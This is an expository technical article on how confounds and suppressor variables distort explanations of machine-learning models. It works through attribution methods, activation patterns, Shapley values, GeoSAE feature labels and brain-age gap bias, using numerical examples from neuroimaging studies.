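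In simulated data with 17 variables, the method ranked the five true confounders highest across repeated runs. In a randomised HIV trial, where no variable should confound the treatment, the shares were close to zero. When the researchers altered the treatment and outcome in the trial data to introduce confounding, the method found the confounders.

Ordinary feature importance doesn't show which variables to control for, because a variable can predict the treatment very well and have no bearing on the outcome. Brockschmidt and colleagues define bias as the distance from the estimate that adjusts for every measured variable, so they assume that these variables include every confounder, that all of them precede the treatment, and that every kind of patient could have received either option. If one of the variables is a collider, that estimate may be wrong, and so may the total bias that is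 divided among the variables. A variable whose share of the bias is zero may still be a confounder, since its contributions can cancel out.

### Confounds that nobody measured

In brain imaging, the measured variables are unlikely to include every confounder. *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and colleagues, 2019) pooled 12,207 scans from 15 studies and trained a classifier to predict which study a scan came from, mainly using healthy participants. The classifier was right 42.2% of the time using only age and sex, and 73.3% of the time using the volumes and thicknesses of brain regions, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. So the brain measurements contain information about the study that age and sex don't explain. Scanners and image processing probably account for some of it, and differences in who volunteered for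 the rest. A disease classifier can use this information just as it can use traces of a hospital's scanner.

Controlling for a measured variable can increase the bias from a hidden confounder. Suppose a hidden variable produces a correlation of 0.25 between a feature and the target, and a measured variable correlates at 0.60 with the feature but is uncorrelated with the target. Controlling for the measured variable raises the spurious correlation to 0.31, because it removes some of the feature's variation but none of the confounding.

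Pölsterl and Wachinger try to reconstruct the hidden confound from the features. A scanner affects many brain regions, so it should leave a shared pattern across them. They fit a model that explains all the regional measurements by known influences, such as age, plus a few hidden factors, and then control for each person's values on those factors. In one of their partly simulated datasets, where they knew the true effects, the error was 20.1 with no control, 19.4 when they controlled for age, and 17.4 when they controlled for the hidden factors. Controlling for all the true confounders gave 17.9, so the hidden factors worked as well as could be expected, though most of the error did not come from confounding.

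This works only if no hidden confound affects only one region and the factor model fits the data. It could also remove the signal of the disease, because Alzheimer's also leaves a shared pattern across many regions. Pölsterl and Wachinger's diagram includes tau among the known influences, which should help, but many datasets lack tau measurements.

A sensitivity analysis needs less from the data, and Cinelli and colleagues recommend it when no choice of controls removes the bias. In the simplest version for a partial correlation, a hidden confound reduces the correlation to zero if the product of its own correlations with the feature and the target, with age held fixed, equals that partial correlation. Feature B in the earlier table had a partial correlation of 0.29 with the diagnosis, so a hidden variable would have to correlate at about 0.54 with both the feature and the diagnosis to account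 for it. Its correlation with the diagnosis would then be about as strong as age's. For feature A, with a partial correlation of 0.08, correlations of 0.28 would be enough.

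## Why a classifier gives weight to inputs unrelated to the target

Training a classifier with several inputs is already a kind of control, because all the weights are set together and each input's weight depends on what that input adds to the others. The classifier's explanation can therefore differ from the raw correlations even if no one has adjusted for anything.

Because of this built-in control, a classifier can give a large weight to an input that has no relation to the target. The size of the hippocampus, for example, depends on head size as well as on disease. Suppose that head size has no relation to Alzheimer's. A given hippocampal volume is still stronger evidence of disease in a large head than in a small one, so a classifier that also receives head size can make a better diagnosis. It gives hippocampal volume a negative weight and head size, which acts as a suppressor, a positive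 one, so an explanation based on the weights will list a large head as a sign of Alzheimer's.

The simplest version has two inputs:

x₁ = signal + noise  and  x₂ = noise.

The signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier has to tell whether the signal is positive. With x₁ alone it can be right 75% of the time, and with x₂ alone it can only guess. With both it is always right, because x₁ − x₂ is exactly the signal. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), and anyone who reads them as importance scores will conclude that x₂ matters as much as x₁. (Rescaling the inputs to the same standard deviation changes the weights to 1.41 and −1, which doesn't help much.)

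x₁ has a raw correlation of 0.71 with the signal, and x₂ has a raw correlation of zero. But signal and noise both affect x₁, which makes it a collider, so x₂ has a partial correlation of −1 with the signal when x₁ is held fixed.

### Activation patterns

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and others proposed a correction for linear models, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the noise. The matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the product is

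(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

Each entry in the activation pattern is the covariance between one input and the classifier's score. The entry for x₂ is zero because the score, x₁ − x₂, no longer contains any noise.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes the weights as a backward model, which recovers the signal from the inputs, and the pattern as a forward model, which shows how the signal appears in the inputs. In its example, a classifier detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a sensor over a second, unaffected region to cancel noise. The weights would highlight both regions, even though the second is unrelated to the seizures.

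### Which attribution methods credit suppressors

Few people explain a deep network by listing its weights, but many attribution methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that most of the popular methods they analyzed assign importance to the suppressor in a more general version of the two-input problem. In this version, the noise can differ in size between the inputs and need not be identical.

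The table gives the scores for the classifier x₁ − x₂ from the simple example. For methods that explain one person at a time, the person has a signal of 1 and noise of 2, so x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the classifier outputs 1.

| Method | What it measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per unit of the input | 1 | −1 |
| LIME | Weight in a linear model that imitates the classifier near this person | 1 | −1 |
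| Integrated gradients | Gradient along a path from a baseline of zero, times the distance | 3 | −2 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that brings the score to the decision boundary | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the input is deleted | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the input is shuffled between people | 4 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the input with the score | 1 | 0 |

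Haufe and colleagues also include layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables. This method passes a prediction back through a network layer by layer, and for a linear model it reduces to the weights.

Wilming and colleagues found that two methods besides the activation pattern give the suppressor exactly zero. Both average the score over everyone who has the same value of one input, then measure how this average changes with the input. In the example, people with a high x₂ have the same average score as people with a low x₂, because their x₁ is higher too. A version of Shapley values that divides up the model's R² also gave zero when it reused one trained model for every subset of inputs, but it gave the suppressor some importance when it used a separate model for each subset.

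Keeping only the top-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. In the general version, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative input's weight is the correlation between the two noises times the ratio of the noise in x₁ to the noise in x₂. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative input's weight.

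In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested explanation methods on simulated 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A good explanation would highlight only the left side. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how well each explanation separated signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activation patterns scored close to 1 when the signal was strong. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even though the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which held only the signal.

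In the same study, Haufe and colleagues proposed that a feature can count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They call this requirement the statistical association property and describe it as necessary but not sufficient. They justify it by how people use explanations. A doctor who sees an irrelevant measurement ranked as important may reject a good classifier, or start to believe that the measurement is a symptom. A patient who acts on a counterfactual explanation may change something that lowers the predicted risk without changing the real risk.

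The usual way to check an explanation is to delete the highlighted inputs and see whether accuracy falls. This check can't detect a suppressor such as x₂. Deleting x₂ cuts the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75%, so an explanation that highlights x₂ passes the check.

However, the requirement is too strict if taken literally. A disease might affect only people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, where half the population carries each variant independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so the requirement would exclude both, even though together they predict it perfectly. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that scoring features one at a time misses this kind of information, and *Scrutinizing XAI* leaves nonlinear problems to future work.

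### Correcting explanations of nonlinear models

Suppressors depend on correlations between inputs, so one remedy is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations that do this, using 16 attribution methods. They used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of small images with T- and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels correlate, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. On average, three of the five transformations brought the explanations nearly back to the quality they had with an unsmoothed background. The gains varied a lot between attribution methods and types of classifier.

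The two-input example suggests why the remedy is only partial. Sphering, one of the three better transformations, changes the weights from (1, −1) to (0.89, −0.45), so the second input still gets half as much weight as the first. The transformed x₂ also correlates at −0.45 with the signal, so it is no longer pure noise. One of the two weaker transformations replaces each input with the part that the other inputs can't predict. For x₂ this part is (noise − signal) / 2, which correlates strongly with the signal, at −0.71, although the original x₂ had no association with the target.

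Activation patterns leave the inputs alone, but the original formula needs a linear model. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended it to models that add up a separate curve for each input. Gjølbye and colleagues went further with PatternLocal, which explains one prediction of any classifier in four steps:

1. Simplify the input. An image might become a few dozen patches of similar pixels, so that there are fewer features to score.
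2. Fit a linear model that imitates the classifier near the image in question. LIME does this by blanking out random patches, recording the classifier's output each time, and giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. The resulting weights can credit suppressors.
3. Apply this linear model to the real training images, which gives each of them a local score.
4. Regress each feature on the local score across the training images, again giving more weight to images close to the one in question. The slope is the feature's importance.

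With the usual penalty, the slope for feature *j* is

a_j = Cov(feature *j*, local score) / (Var(local score) + λ),

where λ steadies the estimate when few training images are nearby. This is an activation pattern computed within a neighbourhood. Using the true labels in the last step would be simpler, but the result would then describe the task and not the classifier.

In a three-input test, the target depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign. The first input had noise added, the second had the same noise subtracted, and the third contained only that noise. LIME and the gradient gave the third input substantial credit, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. Like the gene variants, the first two inputs have no association with the target individually, but PatternLocal still credits them. It measures association with the classifier's local score rather than enforcing the association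 requirement literally, which is more sensible for nonlinear problems.

The mathematical argument for this result assumes that the inputs covary within the neighbourhood as they do in the whole dataset, which is true only if the neighbourhood is wide. For the classifier x₁ − x₂ and a bell-shaped neighbourhood of width *h*, the credit for x₂ relative to x₁ is −1 / (1 + *h*²). The suppressor x₂ therefore gets a tenth as much credit as x₁ at a width of 3 and half as much at a width of 1, and in a very narrow neighbourhood the correction has almost no effect. The correction needs a wide neighbourhood, but the linear imitation of a strongly curved classifier is accurate only in a narrow one.

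On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes, or when the shapes could move and rotate. As the share of smoothed noise in the background grew, the other methods' explanations got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about the same. In the hardest case, with moving shapes on a smoothed background, PatternLocal did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the classifier.

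The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance:

| Method | All features | Only features scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 |

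With all features included, PatternLocal did worse than every method tested except LIME. It came first only when the comparison was limited to the highest scores. Even then, 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly from scan to scan. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks is too strong.

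The comparison also favoured PatternLocal because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several competitors had none. The researchers tuned these settings by comparing each method's explanations with the true answers on a separate set of images, which isn't possible for a real diagnostic classifier because nobody has the true answers. A further test used recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. Gjølbye and colleagues describe the explanations as physiologically plausible, which is weaker evidence than a known answer. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the case being explained, and images that line up with each other, as brain scans usually do. This rules out most everyday photographs.

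### Faithful to the model or to the data

All these corrections are designed to give x₂ a score of zero, but some users need to know that the classifier uses x₂. Suppose a clinic installs the classifier, and the clinic's equipment wrongly records x₂ as noise unrelated to the noise in x₁. Accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, which is worse than using x₁ alone. The clinic could have learned from the weights, but not from the activation pattern, that x₂ mattered.

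Haufe and colleagues reply that it isn't clear what "using" an input means here. Changing x₂ alone changes the score, but in the training data x₁ always rises and falls with x₂, and the score is unrelated to x₂ across real people. Both descriptions of the classifier are correct. It is sensible to report the weight and the pattern side by side, since a large weight with a pattern near zero identifies a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI* suggests keeping only the features that both kinds of explanation highlight, but this would remove x₂ from the report, and the clinic would again get no warning.

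The same disagreement runs through the literature on Shapley values. Applied to a classifier, they divide the difference between one person's score and the average score among the inputs, according to how much the expected score changes when each input becomes known. This requires an expected score for cases where some inputs are still unknown, and there are two common ways to get one:

- Marginal Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs with values from people chosen at random, whatever the known inputs are.
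- Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values from people who match on the known inputs.

In the earlier example, the person with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 has a score of 1, against an average of 0. In the marginal version, learning x₁ always adds 3 to the expected score and learning x₂ always subtracts 2, so the values are 3 and −2. In the conditional version, someone who knows only that x₁ is 3 expects a score of 1.5, because on average half of x₁ is signal. Someone who knows only x₂ expects 0. So x₁ adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.25. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of −0.25, so conditioning shrinks the suppressor's share but doesn't remove it.

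Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional feature rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a classifier on loan data to predict default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. To test which ranking better identifies the genes behind an outcome, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model relied on one gene from each correlated group and conditioning spread the credit to the others.

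The loan experiment was almost certain to give the result it did, since it measures changes in the model's own output. It doesn't measure whether the applicants would have become more likely to repay. The gene experiment is more informative, but the genes caused the response, so the data had none of the suppressors that arise when the target affects the inputs.

Both versions have a drawback. In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted mortality without using body mass index (BMI), and the conditional values still gave BMI some credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on stand-ins for a protected attribute, but it is a strange way to describe a model that doesn't use BMI. Marginal values give no credit to unused inputs, but they require the model's output for combinations that hardly exist, such as a very large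 hippocampus in a very small head. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, the model's output means little for such inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the conditional version as causally unsound and recommends the marginal one. That is good advice for describing a model, but the example gives little reason to trust either version as a description of the world.

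Martin and Haufe illustrate the danger with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, but in their simulation breakfast has no effect on diabetes. Conditional Shapley values still give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against the disease, because it could also explain a high glucose reading. In a second simulation, a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes but gets a negative score for a similar reason. BMI meets the requirement of being associated with the target, yet its score has the wrong sign.

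The proposed alternative, cc-Shapley, calculates what each input adds when the other inputs are set from outside rather than observed. A glucose level that someone has set artificially carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. For the person in the two-input example, the values would be 1.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These no longer add up to the score of 1, although many people want Shapley values to add up to the score. The method also needs a correct causal diagram, and its present form is too slow for more than a few inputs and doesn't apply to images.

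### Why a confound passes the test

These corrections for suppressors do not remove confounds, because a confounded feature is associated with the target and so meets the association requirement. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a watermark in an image classification task, and *Feature salience* (2026) examines watermarks experimentally.

For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, the activation pattern equals the raw covariance of each input with the target. A classifier trained on the four invented features A to D, with or without age as an input, would therefore have an activation pattern of 0.40, 0.30, 0.00 and 0.20 for those features, the same as their raw correlations with the diagnosis. Feature A again ranks highest, although age accounts for nearly all of its correlation. If age was an input, the weights were already adjusted for it, and the activation pattern removes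 that adjustment.

Feature C is more troubling because it could be a real marker of the disease that age masks, and the association requirement would exclude it. C has no raw correlation with the diagnosis but improves prediction when age is also an input, so by correlations alone it is a suppressor. Correlations can't distinguish a masked marker from a harmless source of noise, or a mediator from a confound.

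An analyst who has measured the confound can deal with both problems by also controlling for it when computing the pattern. If age is an input to the linear classifier, and the part that age predicts is removed from each feature and from the classifier's score, the covariance between feature and score is 0.05 for A, 0.25 for B and C, and −0.10 for D. These covariances are the numerators of the partial correlations. An input like x₂, which has no relation to the diagnosis at any age, still gets zero.

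## Labelling a model's outputs and internal features by what they correlate with

Age can cause analysts to mislabel a latent feature when they name it after the clinical variable it correlates with most strongly. The same can happen with a model's output, for example when researchers treat an overestimate of someone's age as a sign of accelerated ageing and look for its correlates.

### How GeoSAE names a feature

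Nerrise and colleagues started with BrainIAC, a 12-layer network trained on more than 85,000 brain scans without diagnoses. Each layer reduces a scan to 768 numbers. Their sparse autoencoder, GeoSAE, rewrites these numbers as 1,536 possible features, with at most 16 active for any one scan. Most features never become active. An ordinary sparse autoencoder left only 23 in use at the ninth layer. GeoSAE raised this to 161 by adding a training penalty that pushes scans that produce similar activity in BrainIAC towards similar features.

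The scans for the main analysis came from ADNI, 13,218 of them from 1,974 people. The labelling rule has five steps:

1. Rank the scans by the feature's activity, by age and by each of eight clinical variables, and compute the correlations between the ranks. The eight variables are sex, diagnosis, APOE4 (a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's) and five other conditions: high blood pressure, high blood fats, depression, type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease.
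2. Use the partial correlation formula to remove the part of each correlation that age accounts for.
3. Keep the pairs of features and variables that pass at a false discovery rate of 5%.
4. Find the variable with the largest remaining correlation, positive or negative, and give the feature that variable's category. Diagnosis makes a feature "AD-related", APOE4 makes it "genetic", and any of the five other conditions makes it "comorbidity".
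5. If no variable remains, call the feature "aging" if it has a significant raw correlation with age, and "non-specific" if it doesn't.

Age therefore comes last. In the earlier invented example, feature A had a correlation of 0.70 with age and 0.40 with the diagnosis, and the correlation with the diagnosis fell to 0.08 after controlling for age. With 13,218 scans, a correlation of 0.08 is easily significant, so A would count as AD-related unless another variable had a larger adjusted correlation. The label means that the feature has some relation to the diagnosis beyond what age predicts, not that it mainly reflects the disease.

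The fourth step can also label features differently because of small differences in correlation. A feature with adjusted correlations of 0.12 with APOE4 and 0.11 with the diagnosis is labelled "genetic", though the difference could easily be noise. APOE4 and the diagnosis are also related, because the variant raises the risk of the disease, and the rule doesn't adjust either one for the other. Some "genetic" features may therefore correlate with APOE4 only because they correlate with the disease.

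### Nearly every feature, or none

In one experiment, Nerrise and colleagues removed the age adjustment, and no feature received the AD-related label because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with an Alzheimer's diagnosis. This result seems to contradict their paper's warning that, without correction, nearly every feature would look related to Alzheimer's.

The warning and the experiment use different rules. The warning counts a feature as AD-related if it has any significant raw correlation with the diagnosis. The experiment gives each feature the name of its strongest raw correlate, and age is one of the candidates. Applied to the four invented features, with a large sample and only age and diagnosis to choose from, the rules give these labels:

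| Feature | Any raw correlation with diagnosis | Strongest raw correlation | Age-adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disease | Age | Disease |
| B | Disease | Disease | Disease |
| C | None | Age | Disease |
| D | Disease | Age | Disease |

Age tends to come out strongest because, when it is a feature's only link to the diagnosis, the feature's correlation with the diagnosis is always smaller than its correlation with age. But all 161 features correlate more strongly with age than with the diagnosis, even the seven that the adjusted rule labels AD-related.

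The warning is also too broad for these data. At the ninth layer, 122 of the 161 features were non-specific, meaning they had no significant correlation with age even before adjustment. Age can't have made those features look related to Alzheimer's, so the warning applies to at most 39 features.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustment, because it both removed the adjustment and added age to the list of possible labels. The adjusted rule has to leave age out, since holding age fixed leaves no variation in age to correlate with. A cleaner test would use raw correlations with the same eight variables and count how many features' labels changed.

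The adjustment itself may have had little effect here. In the part of ADNI that Lepcha and colleagues used, patients were only half a year older than healthy participants. Given the spread of ages in the GeoSAE data, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 between age and diagnosis. Age would then explain only 0.02 of feature A's raw correlation of 0.40, and controlling for age would raise the correlation to 0.53, because it removes variation in A that is unrelated to the diagnosis. The link between age and diagnosis may be stronger across the GeoSAE scans, since people were followed for years and some developed the disease as they aged. If it isn't, the change from no AD-related features to seven comes mostly from removing age from the list of possible labels.

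### Does prediction validate the labels?

Nerrise and colleagues checked the labels by predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. Of the 926 people, 343 did. They gave different sets of features to a simple classifier and measured its AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Input to the classifier | Number of inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AD-related features | 7 | 0.720 |
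| Comorbidity features | 13 | 0.507 |
| Random features | 16 | 0.574 |
| Most frequently active features | 16 | 0.746 |
| Principal components | 16 | 0.734 |
| BrainIAC's full output | 768 | 0.687 |
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 3 | 0.643 |

The contrast between 0.720 and 0.507 is the main evidence that the labels separate Alzheimer's from other illnesses. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the AD-related and comorbidity features probably also differ in how often they are active. The 16 most active features include five AD-related ones and no comorbidity ones. A feature that is almost always zero can't predict much, whatever its label. The random features, most of which come from outside the top 16, also do poorly. The comorbidity classifier identified only 0.4% of the people who developed Alzheimer's, as one would expect if its inputs hardly varied. A fairer comparison would use AD-related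 and comorbidity features that are active about equally often.

Removing the AD-related features lowered the AUC by only 0.017, although the paper describes them as necessary for the prediction. If the AUC was close to 0.746 before the removal, the remaining features still reached about 0.73, slightly more than the AD-related features alone. So features with other labels also contain a good deal of information about who will develop the disease.

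The timing of the scans is also a problem, because the classifier used each person's latest scan and the paper doesn't mention excluding scans taken after someone had developed Alzheimer's. If such scans were included, part of the task was recognising the disease rather than predicting it.

Even a perfect score would show only that the features predict the disease, not that the age adjustment worked. Labels don't affect how well a feature predicts, and the 16 principal components, which have no labels, scored 0.734. Features that track age could also predict the disease if the people who developed it were older. To test the adjustment, the researchers could have chosen one set of features by raw correlation with the diagnosis and another by adjusted correlation, then compared how well each set predicts the disease among people of the same age.

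Replication in a second cohort is better evidence. Nerrise and colleagues applied the same network and autoencoder, without retraining, to 1,266 scans of 690 people in AIBL, an Australian study with a larger share of healthy participants. The features' age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis agreed across the two cohorts at *r* = 0.89, and six features met the rule for being AD-related, compared with seven in ADNI. This agreement doesn't depend on significance tests and would be unlikely by chance. But a confound present in both cohorts would replicate too. The features' correlations with age, which are not a sign of disease, agreed at *r* = 0.84.

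### What remains after adjusting for age

The rule controls only for age. Scanner manufacturer was associated with between 11 and 29 features in each layer. According to the researchers, these features are concentrated in the last three layers, which is one reason they preferred the ninth. Choosing the ninth layer reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The researchers had the manufacturer on record, so they could have added it to the partial correlations as a second control variable.

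Medication is harder to interpret. The Alzheimer's drug memantine was associated with 26 of the 161 features, although only seven carry the AD label. Nerrise and colleagues connect this with known effects of Alzheimer's drugs on brain structure. A simpler explanation is that doctors prescribe memantine to people with more advanced disease, so the drug is a marker of severity. In that case, many features with other labels also vary with the disease, which a single label per feature doesn't show.

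Repeated scans may also make the labels look more certain than they are. Each person contributed 6.7 scans on average, and the paper doesn't describe correcting for this in the labelling step, although the prediction test used one scan per person. If a feature correlates at 0.9 between two scans of the same person and diagnoses never change, the 13,218 scans contain about as much information as 2,200 separate people. A correlation of 0.03 would then appear to have *p* ≈ 0.0006, when the correct value is about 0.16. The problem matters most for weak correlations, and using one scan per person or resampling whole people instead of scans could avoid it.

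Despite these faults, the method is more careful than its predecessors. According to Nerrise and colleagues, earlier work that labelled sparse autoencoder features in biology did not adjust for any other variables. They cite Le and colleagues on pathology slides, Dasdelen and colleagues on blood cells, and Simon and Zou on proteins. A feature of a pathology network that seems to track a gene's activity could instead reflect which hospital stained the slide, if that gene tends to be active in the hospital's patients.

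### Word identity in language models

Researchers often study language models with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. The word's identity is a confound because it influences both the activity and the part of speech. For example, "the" is always an article, so any layer that still records which word it received will seem to encode grammar.

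To measure what a layer adds beyond a word's identity, researchers usually train one probe on the layer's activity and another on the word's identity, then subtract the second probe's accuracy from the first's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, argue that this measures the wrong thing. They instead compare a probe trained on the word's identity with one trained on both the identity and the layer's activity, and take the improvement as what the layer adds.

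The two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose the word alone gives the right part of speech 90% of the time, and the remaining cases are words such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb. A deep layer might have lost most of the information about which word it is but still distinguish nouns from verbs in exactly these cases. On its own, the layer might reach 60% accuracy, so subtraction gives −30 points and the layer appears to contain no useful information. But combining the layer with the word's identity raises accuracy from 90% to 100%. The layer's contribution appears only after controlling for word identity, just as feature C's link to the diagnosis appeared only after controlling for age. After accounting for word identity, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information was available in deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

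### Why the brain-age gap correlates with age

A model's final output can be mislabelled as easily as its internal features. The best-known case in brain imaging is the brain-age gap. Researchers train a model to predict healthy people's ages from their scans, apply it to other people, and subtract each person's true age from the prediction. They usually interpret a positive gap as a sign that the person's brain has aged faster than normal.

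But the gap is related to age even in perfectly healthy people, as Le, Kuplicki and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE*. No scan reveals age exactly, so a model that tries to keep its errors small makes predictions closer to the average. Suppose the average age is 50 and the model explains 64% of the variance in age. A typical 70-year-old gets a prediction of 50 + 0.64 × 20 = 62.8 and a gap of −7.2 years. A typical 30-year-old gets 37.2 and a gap of +7.2. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and true age, a least-squares model gives

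correlation of gap with age = −√(1 − *r*²).

Le and colleagues trained a model on 475 healthy volunteers and applied it to 489 other people, many with depression, anxiety or addiction. Its predictions correlated at 0.82 with true age. At that accuracy, the formula gives a correlation of −0.57 between gap and age, and the observed value was −0.63. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning* (Feng, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and true age, after training on a sample with roughly equal numbers at every age, and the formula still gives −0.24. A model that learned nothing would predict the average age for everyone, so the gap would be that average minus the person's true age.

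Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging*, add other causes, including noisy brain measurements and limited age ranges in study samples. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* reports that the same artefact affects measures of cognitive resilience, which compare people's test scores with the scores predicted from their brain scans.

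The artefact can look like a real difference between groups. In *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026) applied four public models to 1,634 people from four datasets. They found that the gap between predicted and actual age differed between datasets largely because the datasets had different age distributions.

The standard correction uses linear regression to predict the gap between predicted and actual age from actual age, then keeps the residuals. An analyst can instead leave the gap uncorrected and control for actual age in later analyses. Subtracting actual age from the prediction makes no difference once actual age is held fixed, so the gap and predicted age have the same partial correlation with any other variable.

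Subtracting a single line doesn't always remove the brain-age gap's trend with age. In *Improved prediction of brain age using multimodal neuroimaging data*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied 839 people aged 8 to 21 and corrected the gap with a curve. The corrected gap had no correlation with age over the whole sample, but it still rose with age in males and fell in females. These trends disappeared only when they fitted a separate curve for each sex. Sometimes a difference in trends between groups is the finding. In *Depression and aging*, the gap changed less steeply with age in people with depression than in controls. Correcting for age left this result unchanged, because subtracting the same line from both groups can't alter the difference between their slopes.

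### Which measures track the gap

Le and colleagues correlated the gap with 154 clinical and physical measures, before and after correcting it for age. Seventeen measures were significant before the correction and six after it, with only one in both lists. Some of the changes were large:

| Measure | Correlation with age | With the raw gap | With the corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat percentage | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
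| Physical function | −0.33 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Lean body mass | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Negative consequences of drinking | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

In the raw gap, higher body fat is associated with a younger-looking brain. Older people in the sample had more body fat, and the model underestimated their ages, which is enough to produce the association. The same artefact hid an association in the opposite direction for waist-to-hip ratio. Real data can't show which of the six remaining associations are genuine, so Le and colleagues also simulated some variables that affected the brain and others that didn't. Controlling for age reduced the false positives and made the real effects easier to detect.

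Anatomical measures can change in the same way. Busby, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2022), in *White matter hyperintensity load is associated with premature brain aging*, measured white matter lesions, small areas of damage that usually come from diseased blood vessels, in 166 healthy adults. Lesion volume rose with age (correlation 0.56), while the gap fell (−0.24). With age held fixed, lesion volume and the gap correlated at 0.23. The partial correlation formula implies a raw correlation of only about 0.05, so an analyst who didn't control for age would probably have missed the link.

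Smith and colleagues point out that when a model is fitted by ordinary least squares, the raw gap has zero correlation with every brain measure among the model's inputs. If any correlation were left, the model could have used it to predict age better. Raw correlations therefore can't rank these measures, because they are all zero, even for the measures the model relies on most.

Controlling for age replaces the zeros with something almost as predictable. Let *r* again be the correlation between predicted and true age, and let r_xa be the correlation of a brain measure with age. Putting these into the partial correlation formula gives

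partial correlation with the gap = r_xa·√(1 − *r*²) / (*r*·√(1 − r_xa²)).

If *r* is 0.8, a region whose volume correlates at −0.6 with age has a partial correlation of −0.56 with the gap. For a region that correlates at −0.3 with age, the partial correlation is −0.24, and for a region unrelated to age it is zero. Ranking the measures by partial correlation always gives the same order as ranking them by their correlation with age. An analyst who controls for age and reports the regions that "drive" the gap may only be listing the regions that shrink most with age.

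Smith and colleagues compared the corrected gap with 2,641 brain measures in about 19,000 people from UK Biobank. The total volumes of grey and white matter correlated most strongly with the gap. The researchers compressed the measures before fitting the model and tested it on people left out of the fitting, so the formula holds only approximately for their results. It still gives a good idea of the correlation to expect when a measure has no special relation to the gap. The lesions in the study by Busby and colleagues are more informative because they were measured on a different kind of scan and were not an input to the model.

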